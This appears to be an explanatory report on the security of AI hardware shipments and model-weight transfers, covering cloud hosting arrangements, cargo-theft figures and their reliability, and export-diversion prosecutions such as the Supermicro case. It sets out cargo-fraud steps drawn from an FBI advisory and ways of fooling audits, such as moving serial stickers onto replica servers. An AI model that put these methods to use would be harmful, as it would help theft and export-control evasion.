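# Security of AI Chip Shipments and Model-Weight Transfers Between Contractors

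## What changes hands when AI hardware and models are outsourced

Securing AI chip shipments and model-weight transfers means keeping AI hardware and models safe as they pass between the organisations that make, carry, run and test them. The developer, the company that trains and owns a model, rarely owns the rest of the chain. It usually rents machines from a compute provider, such as a cloud company. The provider bought those machines from a server builder, which bought the main chips from another company. Contractors, meaning outside firms and workers, do other jobs such as shipping, data labelling and model testing.

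Both hardware and information move along this chain. The hardware includes AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known), and the servers that hold several of them. The most important information is the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model.

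A handover is any point at which hardware, a copy of a model, or access to either passes from one organisation to another. Ownership often doesn't change. For example, a trucking company has custody of a server, meaning actual possession, without owning it. Control is separate from both and belongs to whoever decides what runs on a machine, who can log in and when to install an update. Responsibility for a loss is hard to assign largely because different parties can have ownership, custody and control at once.

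### One server, from chip maker to compute provider

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to make them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of the company's silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of memory, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package the final products. An accelerator therefore passes through several factories before Nvidia sells it. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the buyer is often not the company that will use the accelerator.

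The largest cloud companies tend to design their own servers and have contract manufacturers build them. According to IEEE ComSoc's *How it works* (2025), the cloud company's engineers choose the processors, interconnect and cooling, and a firm such as Quanta, Wiwynn or Foxconn builds to that specification. After installation, the cloud company tunes the firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology* shows circuit boards and chassis going by air or sea from Tainan in Taiwan and Johor Bahru in Malaysia to regional hubs in Mexico, Czechia or Johor Bahru, where workers add the remaining key components and test whole racks before delivery.

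One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 system, a rack with 72 GPUs, has 1.2 million parts. According to Nvidia's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*, Dell can build, test and ship a rack, test it again at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours. These tests establish that the rack works, but not whether anyone altered it on the way, since a careful saboteur would leave it working.

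Between the last factory and the data centre come firms whose trade is freight rather than computing. A freight broker finds a carrier for the load, the carrier moves it, and a warehouse may keep it until the data centre has power and floor space ready. Sale contracts differ on when ownership passes, but the usual position is this:

| Step | Owner | Custody | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication and packaging | Chip company | Foundry, then packaging and assembly firms | Each factory for its own stage; the chip company through tests |
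| Server building | Server builder, or the cloud company that ordered the server | Server builder | Server builder; the buyer at acceptance tests |
| Booking the freight | Seller or buyer, depending on the contract | No change | The broker sees documents only |
| Transport | Seller or buyer | Carrier | The carrier checks seals and counts pieces, and normally opens nothing |
| Storage | Seller or buyer | Warehouse operator | The owner on request; warehouse staff can reach the crates |
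| Installation and use | Compute provider | Compute provider, inside a building that may belong to someone else | The provider; the developer sees what the provider or the chip reports |

The arrangement in the last row can involve several more parties. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, operated 43 data centres at the end of 2025, up from 10 two years earlier. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave leases or licenses its existing data-centre space and does not control the operation of those sites. It reviews the landlords' security measures but cannot ensure that they would stop a cyberattack. Lenders also have a stake, because much of the money for the equipment comes from debt tied to particular assets and backed by customer contracts. Several of the big general-purpose cloud companies are CoreWeave's customers, so a developer may rent from a cloud company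 that rents from CoreWeave, which rents the building. The developer's own contract is only with the cloud company.

Inspection is weak in every case. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) deals with microcontrollers, which are far simpler than accelerators, and even for these it is hard to produce strong evidence that a particular unit is authentic and unmodified before someone builds it into a product. A modern accelerator can sign a statement about the hardware and software it is running (attestation), but this helps only if the chip itself is sound. The most demanding uses require trust in many firms. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rival states that wanted to rely on a shared data centre would need confidence that nobody along the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC,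 Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. The same paper treats hardware backdoors as a minor concern in most other settings because few attackers can plant them.

Better records would help with part of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody for advanced chips, which would record who is responsible for each chip and be checked by random audits. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be held responsible. These records could establish who had a chip, but not what they did to it.

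### One model, from the training cluster to a contractor's account

A developer that rents its training cluster stores its model weights on another company's machines from the first day of training. The developer owns the weights and controls the training software, while the compute provider has custody of the drives and accelerators that store the weights. The developer can inspect its own files and any logs the provider shares, but usually not the building or the layers of the machine beneath its software.

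Selling the model through a cloud company creates more copies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to the Bedrock documentation page *Data protection*, AWS maintains one deployment account per developer in each region where Bedrock is available. After a developer delivers a model, AWS places in those accounts a deep copy of the developer's software for running and training the model. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer cannot access them, the logs, or customers' prompts and answers. This protects customers from the developer, but the developer has to rely on AWS to search the logs for signs that someone has copied its model and to report them.

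Other clouds divide the work differently, and the division may vary between models on the same cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported that on Microsoft's Azure, Microsoft operates inference for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic operates it for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes a choice for customers between hosting on Azure and hosting by Anthropic, with Anthropic running the model in both cases. Under the Azure option, Microsoft has the machines but Anthropic controls what the model on them does, so knowing where the weights are is not enough to know who is looking after them.

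Some customers will not send their data to a cloud, so providers send the model to them. Google Cloud announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would become available on customers' premises, on Nvidia systems bought through Google or a seller of the customer's choice (Shirodkar, 2025). For one version of the product, Google Cloud requires the customer to order and install hardware in an exact configuration that Google has certified. The model runs there inside confidential virtual machines, which rely on hardware features intended to keep data and weights unreadable to a machine's operator while the machine is using them.

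In December 2026 AWS made models from Anthropic and OpenAI available in customers' own data centres as well, through its AI Factories offering (Business Quarter, *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*, 2026). AWS builds and runs the equipment. Prompts, answers and automated safety checks for Claude stay on the site, while management and software updates go through an outside AWS region, according to a Japanese-language summary on HeadTopics. In this arrangement the developer owns the weights and the customer houses them, but AWS has most of the control.

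The hardware and model-weight supply chains meet at the customer's site. If the customer bought the servers through its own supplier, the security of the weights depends partly on a delivery that the developer never saw. Certified configurations and confidential computing are meant to reduce how much the developer must trust that delivery and the customer's staff, but how well they work has to be tested by experiment.

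Outside testers examine models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and their access varies widely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output, or lets the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens everything, including weights and training data. Even white-box testers need not receive a copy of the weights, because they can work on machines that the developer controls. A 2024 study of weight protection by RAND, an American research organisation, notes that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to all the weights.

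The contractor at the end of the chain, perhaps a data labeller working from home, normally has only an account for using the model, not a copy of its weights. The party that runs the model can log what an account holder asks, refuse some requests, limit the volume and close the account. None of these controls apply to someone who has the weights. According to RAND, that person also needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which they may be able to infer from the weights.

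Accounts also carry risks. A thief can steal the password, or the developer can forget to close the account when the contract ends. An account holder can also collect answers on a large scale and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues class distillation as model theft. It is a loss to the developer, but the imitator ends up with different weights, and the developer has a chance to notice the queries.

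### Four ways a handover fails

- Theft: someone takes the goods from their owner by force, stealth or deception. In a fictitious pickup, for example, a criminal with a stolen carrier identity arrives at the warehouse and the staff load the servers for him.
- Diversion: export-controlled goods go to a forbidden user or country after an apparently lawful sale. A buyer might declare a data centre in a permitted country as the end user, the party that will use the servers, and then ship them on.
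- Tampering: the goods arrive, but someone has altered the hardware or its firmware on the way. A warehouse worker who installs modified firmware on a server before delivery would be a case.
- Disclosure: weights or other confidential information reach people who should not have them, through an attack, a mistake or an insider (a person who misuses access given for work). In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

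Theft is the only one of these that victims reliably notice. A compute provider that expected forty racks and received thirty-eight will ask where the other two are. In a diversion, the seller has its money and the buyer has its servers, so neither has a reason to complain. Tampering can also go unnoticed, because a server with altered firmware still passes the count at the loading dock.

Copied weights are the extreme case because the original stays in place and keeps working. The developer may discover the copy from a log or when it appears publicly, as happened with LLaMA, but gets no such signal if the thief keeps the file private and runs it on private machines. Weights also can't be recovered the way police can return a stolen server, because nobody can show that the last copy is gone. RAND describes the leak of at least one leading model as irreversible.

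The file is also smaller than the investment behind it would suggest. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights; Nvidia designed its Blackwell systems with models of that size in mind. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights come to

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte,

which fits on a single ordinary drive. At two bytes per parameter, another common format, the figure is two terabytes, and one drive still holds it. Sending the file is quick where the lines are fast. CoreWeave sells its customers direct connections of 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so the slowest of these could carry the whole model in about 13 minutes and the fastest in 20 seconds, if storage kept up and nothing else was using the line.

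RAND argues that the size of model weights makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, because an engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not terabytes of weights. That seems right as long as somebody limits or watches what leaves the machines. An extra terabyte may not stand out on a network that moves training data in bulk all day.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites 2024 estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

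### The evidence for each failure

Different people notice each of these failures, and they keep different kinds of records. Owners report stolen loads to the police, to insurers and to firms that track cargo crime, some of which publish totals. These totals include only losses that someone noticed and chose to report. Evidence of diversion comes mainly from criminal cases, which can describe single shipments in great detail but cover only the people whom investigators caught. Much of the useful evidence on tampering comes from experiments in which researchers alter a device or try to detect an alteration. These experiments show what is possible but not how often tampering happens.

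The evidence on disclosure consists of incident reports, laboratory experiments and threat analyses. Hurel and colleagues found that companies disclose few incidents involving leading models and that no comprehensive framework exists for reporting them publicly. They say that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. Their paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the work. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed a method of attack if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. Both studies are good guides to what a defender should prepare for, but neither estimates how often attacks happen.

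Figures from these sources can't be added together because they measure different things. A cargo database counts loads, an indictment counts servers or dollars, and an incident report may concern one folder that a contractor left open. The same event can also be counted twice. If someone posing as a carrier collects a load of servers and an accomplice exports them to a prohibited country, the servers can appear in both the theft figures and an export case. Contracts and laws show who must prevent a loss or pay for it, but they are little evidence of whether losses occur. For model weights, a short list of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is low, because a copy is most likely to become known when someone publishes it.

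## Cargo theft records

The most widely quoted figures on stolen freight in the United States and Canada come from CargoNet, a database of thefts that freight companies and police report. Its owner, Verisk, sells data and analysis to insurers. Verisk (2026) estimated that thieves took goods worth nearly $725 million in 2025, 60% more than in 2024, although the number of incidents hardly changed. In 2026 incidents became rarer and the average theft more expensive. These are the figures as Verisk first published them:

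| Period | Incidents | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 3,594 | $725 million |
| January–March 2026 | 767 | $131.6 million |
| April–June 2026 | 677 | $304.6 million |
| July–September 2026 | 547 | $230.1 million |

CargoNet uses "incident" broadly. It confirmed an actual theft in 2,646 of the 3,594 incidents of 2025.

Few cargo thefts involve computers. In the third quarter of 2026, computers and accessories accounted for 20 of 547 incidents, slightly fewer than non-alcoholic drinks, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). But thefts worth $1 million or more rose to 19, from nine a year earlier, and many of those involved high-value electronics or data-centre materials. *How cargo thieves are stealing millions* (Frankel, 2026) describes the theft of 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules worth $31 million, as much as 113 average thefts in 2025.

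Overhaul, a company that sells freight monitoring, has counted thefts of AI equipment separately. It analysed 111 thefts and put losses between June 2025 and June 2026 at more than $150 million, according to Hatzis in *AI cargo thefts top $150 million from June 2025 to June 2026*. Blueconomy's *L'IA viaggia sui camion* adds that the 111 thefts go back to 2023, that all took place in the United States, and that the largest exceeded $100 million. Because the thefts are so few and their values so uneven, one theft can greatly change a year's total.

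### How far the totals can be trusted

The loss figures are estimates, and Verisk's own numbers suggest how it makes them. For the second quarter of 2026, Verisk (2026) gives an average of $564,009 for thefts with a reported value, and warns that a few enormous losses pulled it up. The published total of $304.6 million is that average multiplied by 540. CargoNet recorded 536 thefts and fictitious pickups in the quarter. The total for 2025 fits the same pattern:

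$273,990 average × 2,646 confirmed thefts = $725.0 million.

CargoNet seems to assign the average known value to loads whose value it doesn't know. If it knows the value of half the loads, a $31 million theft adds about $62 million to the total. Owners of expensive goods may also be more likely to report a value, which would push the estimate up further.

CargoNet's largest revision raised its figure for losses in the third quarter of 2025 from $111.9 million to $205.1 million. A change of method could explain the increase. At the average of $336,787 per theft that Verisk (2025) gave when it first published the quarter, the original figure covers about 332 thefts and the revised one about 609. The original may be the sum of the known values, and the revised figure an estimate for every theft. Losses in the third quarter of 2026 were double the original figure for the year before, but only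 12% above the revised one.

Counts also grow as late reports come in. CargoNet's annual release lists 3,594 incidents in 2025 and 3,607 in 2024, each counted up to 12 January of the following year. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives 3,854 for 2024, probably because that figure includes many more months of late reports. Incidents stayed level in 2025 when both years are counted to the same cutoff, but appear to fall by 7% if the 2025 count is compared with the later 2024 figure.

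The three quarters of 2026, as first published, add up to 1,991 incidents and $666.3 million, but CargoNet's later total for the nine months is 2,072 incidents and $718.9 million. Late reports could explain that difference, but not every discrepancy in the figures. In April, Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) put losses for the first three months at $131.6 million, but in June Verisk gave "more than $121 million" for the first five. Its July estimate for the first half of the year was more than $359 million, but the two quarterly figures for that half add up to $436 million. Perhaps some of these releases count only known values and others extrapolate.

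There is no official count to check CargoNet's figures against. Techstrong.it notes that police may record a stolen load as vehicle theft or as a property crime, depending on the place. An April 2026 FBI advisory gave the same $725 million and the same average of $273,990, so its figures appear to repeat CargoNet's and add no independent support.

Other sources report very different totals because they count different things. The rail industry recorded 75,000 thefts from US freight railways in 2025, worth more than $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). That is twenty times CargoNet's number of incidents, with an average loss of under $3,000. Ma (2026), in *Cargo theft costs U.S. trucking $18 million a day*, reports an estimate for trucking that comes to about $6.6 billion a year, nine times CargoNet's total losses.

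The companies that compile these records also benefit commercially when shippers worry about theft. Verisk's customers are insurers, and Overhaul has promoted Helix, an insurance consortium that offers cover of up to $75 million per policy or load, along with tracking of individual pallets. This is no reason to think that either company invents thefts.

None of these sources gives a theft rate. FreightWaves cautions that thefts of AI equipment may be rising because more of it is on the road, and that these thefts remain a small part of cargo crime. Technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and computing, and Overhaul's $150 million is less than 0.1 per cent of even $200 billion. The comparison is crude, since much of the investment goes on buildings and on sites abroad, but it suggests that theft, though serious for the owner of a stolen load, is a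 minor problem for the overall supply of AI hardware.

### How thieves take a load

Many of the largest thefts begin with an email. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes a scheme that usually runs as follows:

1. The thieves write to a broker or carrier under a false name and include a link, for example to a contract or to a complaint about poor service. The link leads to a false website, which installs remote-control software on the victim's computer.
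2. They use the victim's accounts to advertise loads that do not exist on load boards, the online marketplaces where brokers offer shipments and carriers bid for them. Carriers that reply receive a malicious link too, so one stolen account leads to more.
3. Posing as one of these carriers, they bid for a real load. They change the carrier's contact details in the federal register, so that a broker who looks up the number reaches the thieves, and update its insurance to allow goods it did not carry before.
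4. They pass the job on to another trucking firm or driver (double-brokering) and supply an altered bill of lading, the document that lists the goods and where they are going.
5. The driver delivers to the wrong place, where accomplices move the goods to another truck and take them away to sell.

When thieves use a real carrier's name, the person who collects the servers may be an honest, licensed driver who does not know about the theft. The carrier may learn of it only when a broker calls to ask where the load is.

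Some gangs buy a trucking company with a good record instead of impersonating one. They acquire its federal registration number and a history that freight brokers trust, so they can book loads and never deliver them. According to Truck News' *CargoNet observes thefts declining in Q1, but it's not the full story*, such companies are sold on social media, on online marketplaces and through specialised brokers, with little regulation.

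Thieves can also wait until a real carrier has the goods. They find out which brokerage and carrier are handling a shipment and the names of the people involved. Then they contact the driver, pretend to be from one of those companies and give a new delivery address. Most anti-fraud tools miss this because they check the carrier when the shipper assigns the load, and the carrier is genuine.

Phone tracking has failed in at least one very large theft. The false driver who took the $31 million load agreed to let the shipper track his phone, a common condition for expensive freight. The signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso, and days later the trailer turned up empty in Irwindale, California. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* reports another case, involving about $10 million of server rack components, in which the tracking app apparently received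 false coordinates.

An escort offers little protection if the truck driver works for the thieves. In August 2026, WIRED reported two thefts of data-centre equipment travelling from Silicon Valley to Southern California. In one, a car hit the private escort from behind and drove off. In the other, a car hit the escort and sent it into a spin. Both trucks kept going and disappeared, and both carriers were using recently sold registration numbers.

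WIRED's source was Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now advises companies on cargo crime. TechSpot reports that Pachuca did not give WIRED enough detail to identify the cases, because investigations were still under way. Two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks, one from an escort company and the other from law enforcement sources.

NBC, also citing Pachuca, described two very similar thefts from June 2026. One was of the $10 million load mentioned above, which was bound for Texas. The other was of a $13 million load of server equipment bound for Fayetteville, Georgia, with off-duty police officers among its escorts. The destinations do not match WIRED's account, but a truck from Silicon Valley to either place could well pass through Southern California. The two reports may describe the same two thefts or four different ones.

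Six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million left Oakland for Texas on 29 August in a truck whose operators posed as a food transport company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*. Investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County, California. Oakland police did not receive a report until 13 September, fifteen days after the pickup, which left ample time to sell or export the goods.

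Other thefts happen before the truck is loaded. At Guarulhos airport in São Paulo, two pallets of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, worth about $470,000, disappeared in September, a day after clearing customs. Brazilian police suspect three workers. Two forklift operators employed by an outside firm allegedly took the pallets out of the warehouse, and a worker who checked and released goods allegedly helped get them past the electronic controls. The cards are made for gaming PCs, but a shipment of server chips would be just as vulnerable if a worker responsible for checking the handover took part in the theft.

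The timing of a theft can also suggest inside knowledge. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million in Nvidia chips from a California warehouse within a day of their scheduled delivery to the server maker Supermicro. The thieves could have learned the schedule from an employee or a hacked account.

### Why the counts by method disagree

The reported share of cargo thefts that involve deception ranges from a tenth to nine-tenths, depending on who counts and what they count. Overhaul's general figures for 2025 below come from SupplyChainBrain's *Cargo Thefts Continue to Climb in U.S. as Fraud Tactics Evolve*, and those for early 2026 come from CCJ's *Deceptive pickups drive new wave of cargo crime*.

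| Compiler and period | What it counts | Deception | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CargoNet, April–June 2026 | Reported supply-chain crime in the US and Canada | Fictitious pickup, 23% | Theft 56%, other incidents 21% |
| Overhaul, 2025 | US cargo theft of all sizes | Deceptive pickup, 10% | Pilferage 43%, full truckload 27%, facility 16% |
| Overhaul, January–March 2026 | US cargo theft of all sizes | Deceptive pickup, 10% | Pilferage 37%, full truckload 24%, facility 22%, courier 5% |
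| Overhaul, AI equipment report | US thefts of AI equipment | Fraud of any kind, 92% | Not broken down |

Pilferage accounts for much of the gap between CargoNet's and Overhaul's figures. It means taking a few items from a trailer, usually in the hope that nobody notices. Without pilferage, deceptive pickups would make up about 16% of Overhaul's thefts in early 2026. Compilers may also classify the same theft differently. If a real carrier collects a load and a criminal then misdirects it, one compiler might call that a truckload theft and another a fraud.

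Overhaul's 92% figure for AI equipment uses a wider definition, which includes forged documents, double-brokering and faked messages as well as false pickups. The goods also differ, since a server rack is hard to remove from a trailer at a truck stop, and a trailer full of servers looks like any other from outside. A thief has to know which truck is carrying the servers, and access to a broker's email account can reveal that. Fraud probably does account for most thefts of AI hardware, though the exact percentage depends on how Overhaul found and classified its 111 cases.

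A type of theft can also make up a larger share of incidents while its count falls. Fictitious pickups rose from 18% to roughly 25% of CargoNet's incidents in the third quarter of 2026, but their count fell from 158 in the previous quarter to about 137 (25% of 547). Their share grew because other kinds of theft declined faster.

The compilers agree more closely on where thefts happen. Warehouses and distribution centres were the most common site in CargoNet's third-quarter data, and warehouses accounted for 41% of the thefts Overhaul recorded in early 2026. Goods wait there, and staff release them to people they may never have met. Warehouse pickup looks like the riskiest handover in an AI hardware shipment.

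### Whether the goods go to China

High prices in China give thieves a strong reason to export stolen AI servers. Nvidia's DGX B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and sells for more than $1.1 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. Even five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chip have tripled in price. US export controls create this gap by keeping legal supply out of China. A restricted server can therefore sell for more on the black market than at retail, whereas most stolen goods sell at a steep discount. A thief also avoids the purchase price that a smuggler must pay before diverting a server through a false end user.

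There is much less evidence about where the stolen goods went. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many shipments end up overseas, but the accounts of their remarks include no numbers or list of countries. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established the destination of individual stolen shipments. Verified Carrier, a company that vets carriers, says it has seen suspicious activity in India, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Colombia and Moldova linked to US cargo theft, though this may reflect where the fraudsters are based more than where the servers go.

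Overhaul estimates in its report that 60–70% of stolen AI equipment leaves the United States for illegal markets in China, Russia and Iran. Scott Cornell of TAPA Americas, a cargo security association, gives the same range in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, but for all stolen cargo. Restricted servers probably don't leave the country at the same rate as stolen cargo in general. Neither estimate has a published method, and at least one is probably an experienced person's impression.

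The known recoveries don't establish how much stolen equipment is exported. Police have found stolen data-centre equipment near Chicago and in Southern California, which shows that some of it stays in the United States for at least a while. But police searching American truck yards would miss loads that had already left the country. In the São Paulo case, one of the stolen cards was listed on a Brazilian marketplace for more than $6,000, with its serial number visible in the photographs, so at least some of that load was for sale locally. Much of what thieves take, such as copper wire and cooling equipment, also has an ordinary domestic market.

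Some stolen accelerators very likely reach China, given the high prices buyers there will pay. The share is unknown, so a company assessing the risk should treat the 60–70% figure as informed opinion.

### Checks, trackers and what they achieve

The FBI advises companies to confirm shipment requests and pickups through a separate channel before they release a load, since a familiar name or email address proves little. A warehouse could call the carrier on a number it already had on file, because thieves may have changed the one in the federal register. The FBI also recommends photographing the driver, licence, vehicle and number plates and recording the carrier's registration numbers. These records help investigators and may deter a driver who knows about the theft, but not one whom the thieves have deceived.

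Phone calls are becoming a weaker check. In FreightWaves' *AI deepfakes fueling digitally-enabled crime wave in the freight industry*, Danny Ramon of Overhaul says criminals increasingly use AI-generated voices and invented identities to pass phone checks. A call the warehouse makes to a known number is harder to fake than one it receives, unless the thieves have also taken over the company's phone system, which Verisk says sometimes happens.

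A carrier can change owners soon after a broker approves it, so a single approval is not enough. Brokers can check again before each valuable load whether the carrier's owner, phone number, bank details or insurance have changed. Keith Lewis, who runs operations at CargoNet, wants identity checks to continue from booking to delivery. That would include confirming any change of delivery address with the shipper. Of these checks, only that one deals with misdirection after pickup.

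Trackers have a mixed record. Tracking by phone or app depends on the driver, and both methods failed in the thefts described above. A separate device hidden in the cargo or trailer worked better in at least one case. Kundu's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* describes a tracker in a trailer of stolen copper wire that kept transmitting from a truck yard near Chicago in June 2026, although someone had swapped the trailer's plates. Investigators found a second trailer at the yard with about $1 million of data-centre equipment, and the yard's owner said the suspects had left it a week earlier. A tracker in the trailer is no use once thieves move the goods to another truck, so some shippers put devices on the shipment itself, though thieves can find and remove these devices or jam them.

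TAPA publishes security standards for warehouses and trucking. Companies can seek certification against them, and shippers can write these specific requirements into contracts. But a certificate covers only the company that earned it. If that company's dispatcher gives the load to an impostor, or a criminal re-brokers it to someone else, the goods leave the certified chain. Cornell has also called for thorough checks on drivers.

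It is uncertain whether these measures reduce theft. CargoNet says that earlier anti-fraud tools worked, and its data partly fit that claim. In the second quarter of 2026, thefts through recently bought carriers fell sharply in California and Texas, while fraud through hacked email accounts and misdirected shipments stayed fairly steady. Lewis told Land Line (*Cargo thieves are working smarter as average value per heist doubles*, 2025) that thieves find a way round every new technique. In late 2025 CargoNet saw some groups give up complicated frauds and go back to stealing unattended trailers, while others switched to misdirecting drivers. Thefts at truck stops nearly tripled in the third quarter of 2026 by Overhaul's count (Guthrie, 2026, *Overhaul*), even as CargoNet's overall number fell.

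These figures could mean that tools stop some thefts and push others elsewhere, but they could also reflect more arrests, fewer reports or a few gangs changing their business. Better evidence would compare loss rates for similar shipments with and without a given protection. Insurers are probably best placed to do this, because they know about the loads that arrived as well as those that didn't.

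## Criminal cases on diverted AI servers

Diverted servers don't appear in cargo theft records, but American investigators have obtained orders, private messages and security-camera footage from several schemes. The most detailed case concerns the Californian server maker Supermicro.

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send Supermicro servers to China without the required US export licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

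### The alleged scheme, handover by handover

The prosecutors' account, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, runs as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its name. The defendants and these executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the sales.
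2. Supermicro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its own facilities in Taiwan, and from there to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
3. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. To deceive Supermicro's compliance staff, the conspirators set up thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers. Some of these replicas stood in a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025.
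5. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the replicas. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, then packed everything up again. Security cameras filmed them.

Before the repacking, the servers followed the route listed in the paperwork, so a check on the shipment would have found nothing wrong. The end-user approval process should have stopped the sale, but if the allegations are true, two of the people vouching for the customer worked for the seller.

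The audit had a different weakness. Serial-number stickers can be removed, so an auditor who counts boxes and reads stickers can't be sure that the machines are the right ones. Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other machines. This method was public eight months before Supermicro's August audit. If the auditors had switched on a random sample of servers and read the accelerators' hardware identifiers electronically, they would probably have discovered the replicas.

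Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, or 5% of Supermicro's revenue in that period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). The Justice Department gives this sum as the value of Company-1's purchases, though news reports often treat all of it as diverted. The department's most specific figure for diversion is at least $510 million of servers, sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

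The number of servers is less clear. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds" of diverted servers, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas. The Thai order described below averaged about $227,000 per server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers and $2.5 billion about 11,000.

### What the guilty plea settles

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He admitted four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice, which was not among the three charges announced in March. According to *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a report from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, prosecutors say Sun lied to Commerce Department officials during the December 2025 inspection, when the servers they had come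 to see were already in China. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did, or that everything Company-1 bought went to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that his trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

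It is also unclear how well the replicas worked. The conspirators allegedly reused some of them after the August audit, which suggests that Supermicro's staff had not spotted the fakes. The Justice Department describes the later staging only as an attempt to pass the government's inspection, so the inspectors may not have been fooled.

### Schemes in Texas, Florida and Thailand

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. Prosecutors in Houston said that Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with shipping papers that disguised the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men in related cases. In one, workers at American warehouses allegedly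 replaced Nvidia's labels with ones that read "Sandkyan", apparently an invented company, and the exporters described the chips as generic computer parts.

The Florida case, from November 2025, is smaller. Prosecutors charged four people over exports through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, despite its name, had never taken part in a property deal. One of the four ran an electronics company in Alabama that allegedly supplied the chips. Two shipments allegedly took 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China, and law enforcement stopped two more, which contained H100 and H200 chips. The route ran through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

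In the third scheme, the seller never shipped the servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. The order included 600 servers with chips that needed a licence for export to China. English certified in writing that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

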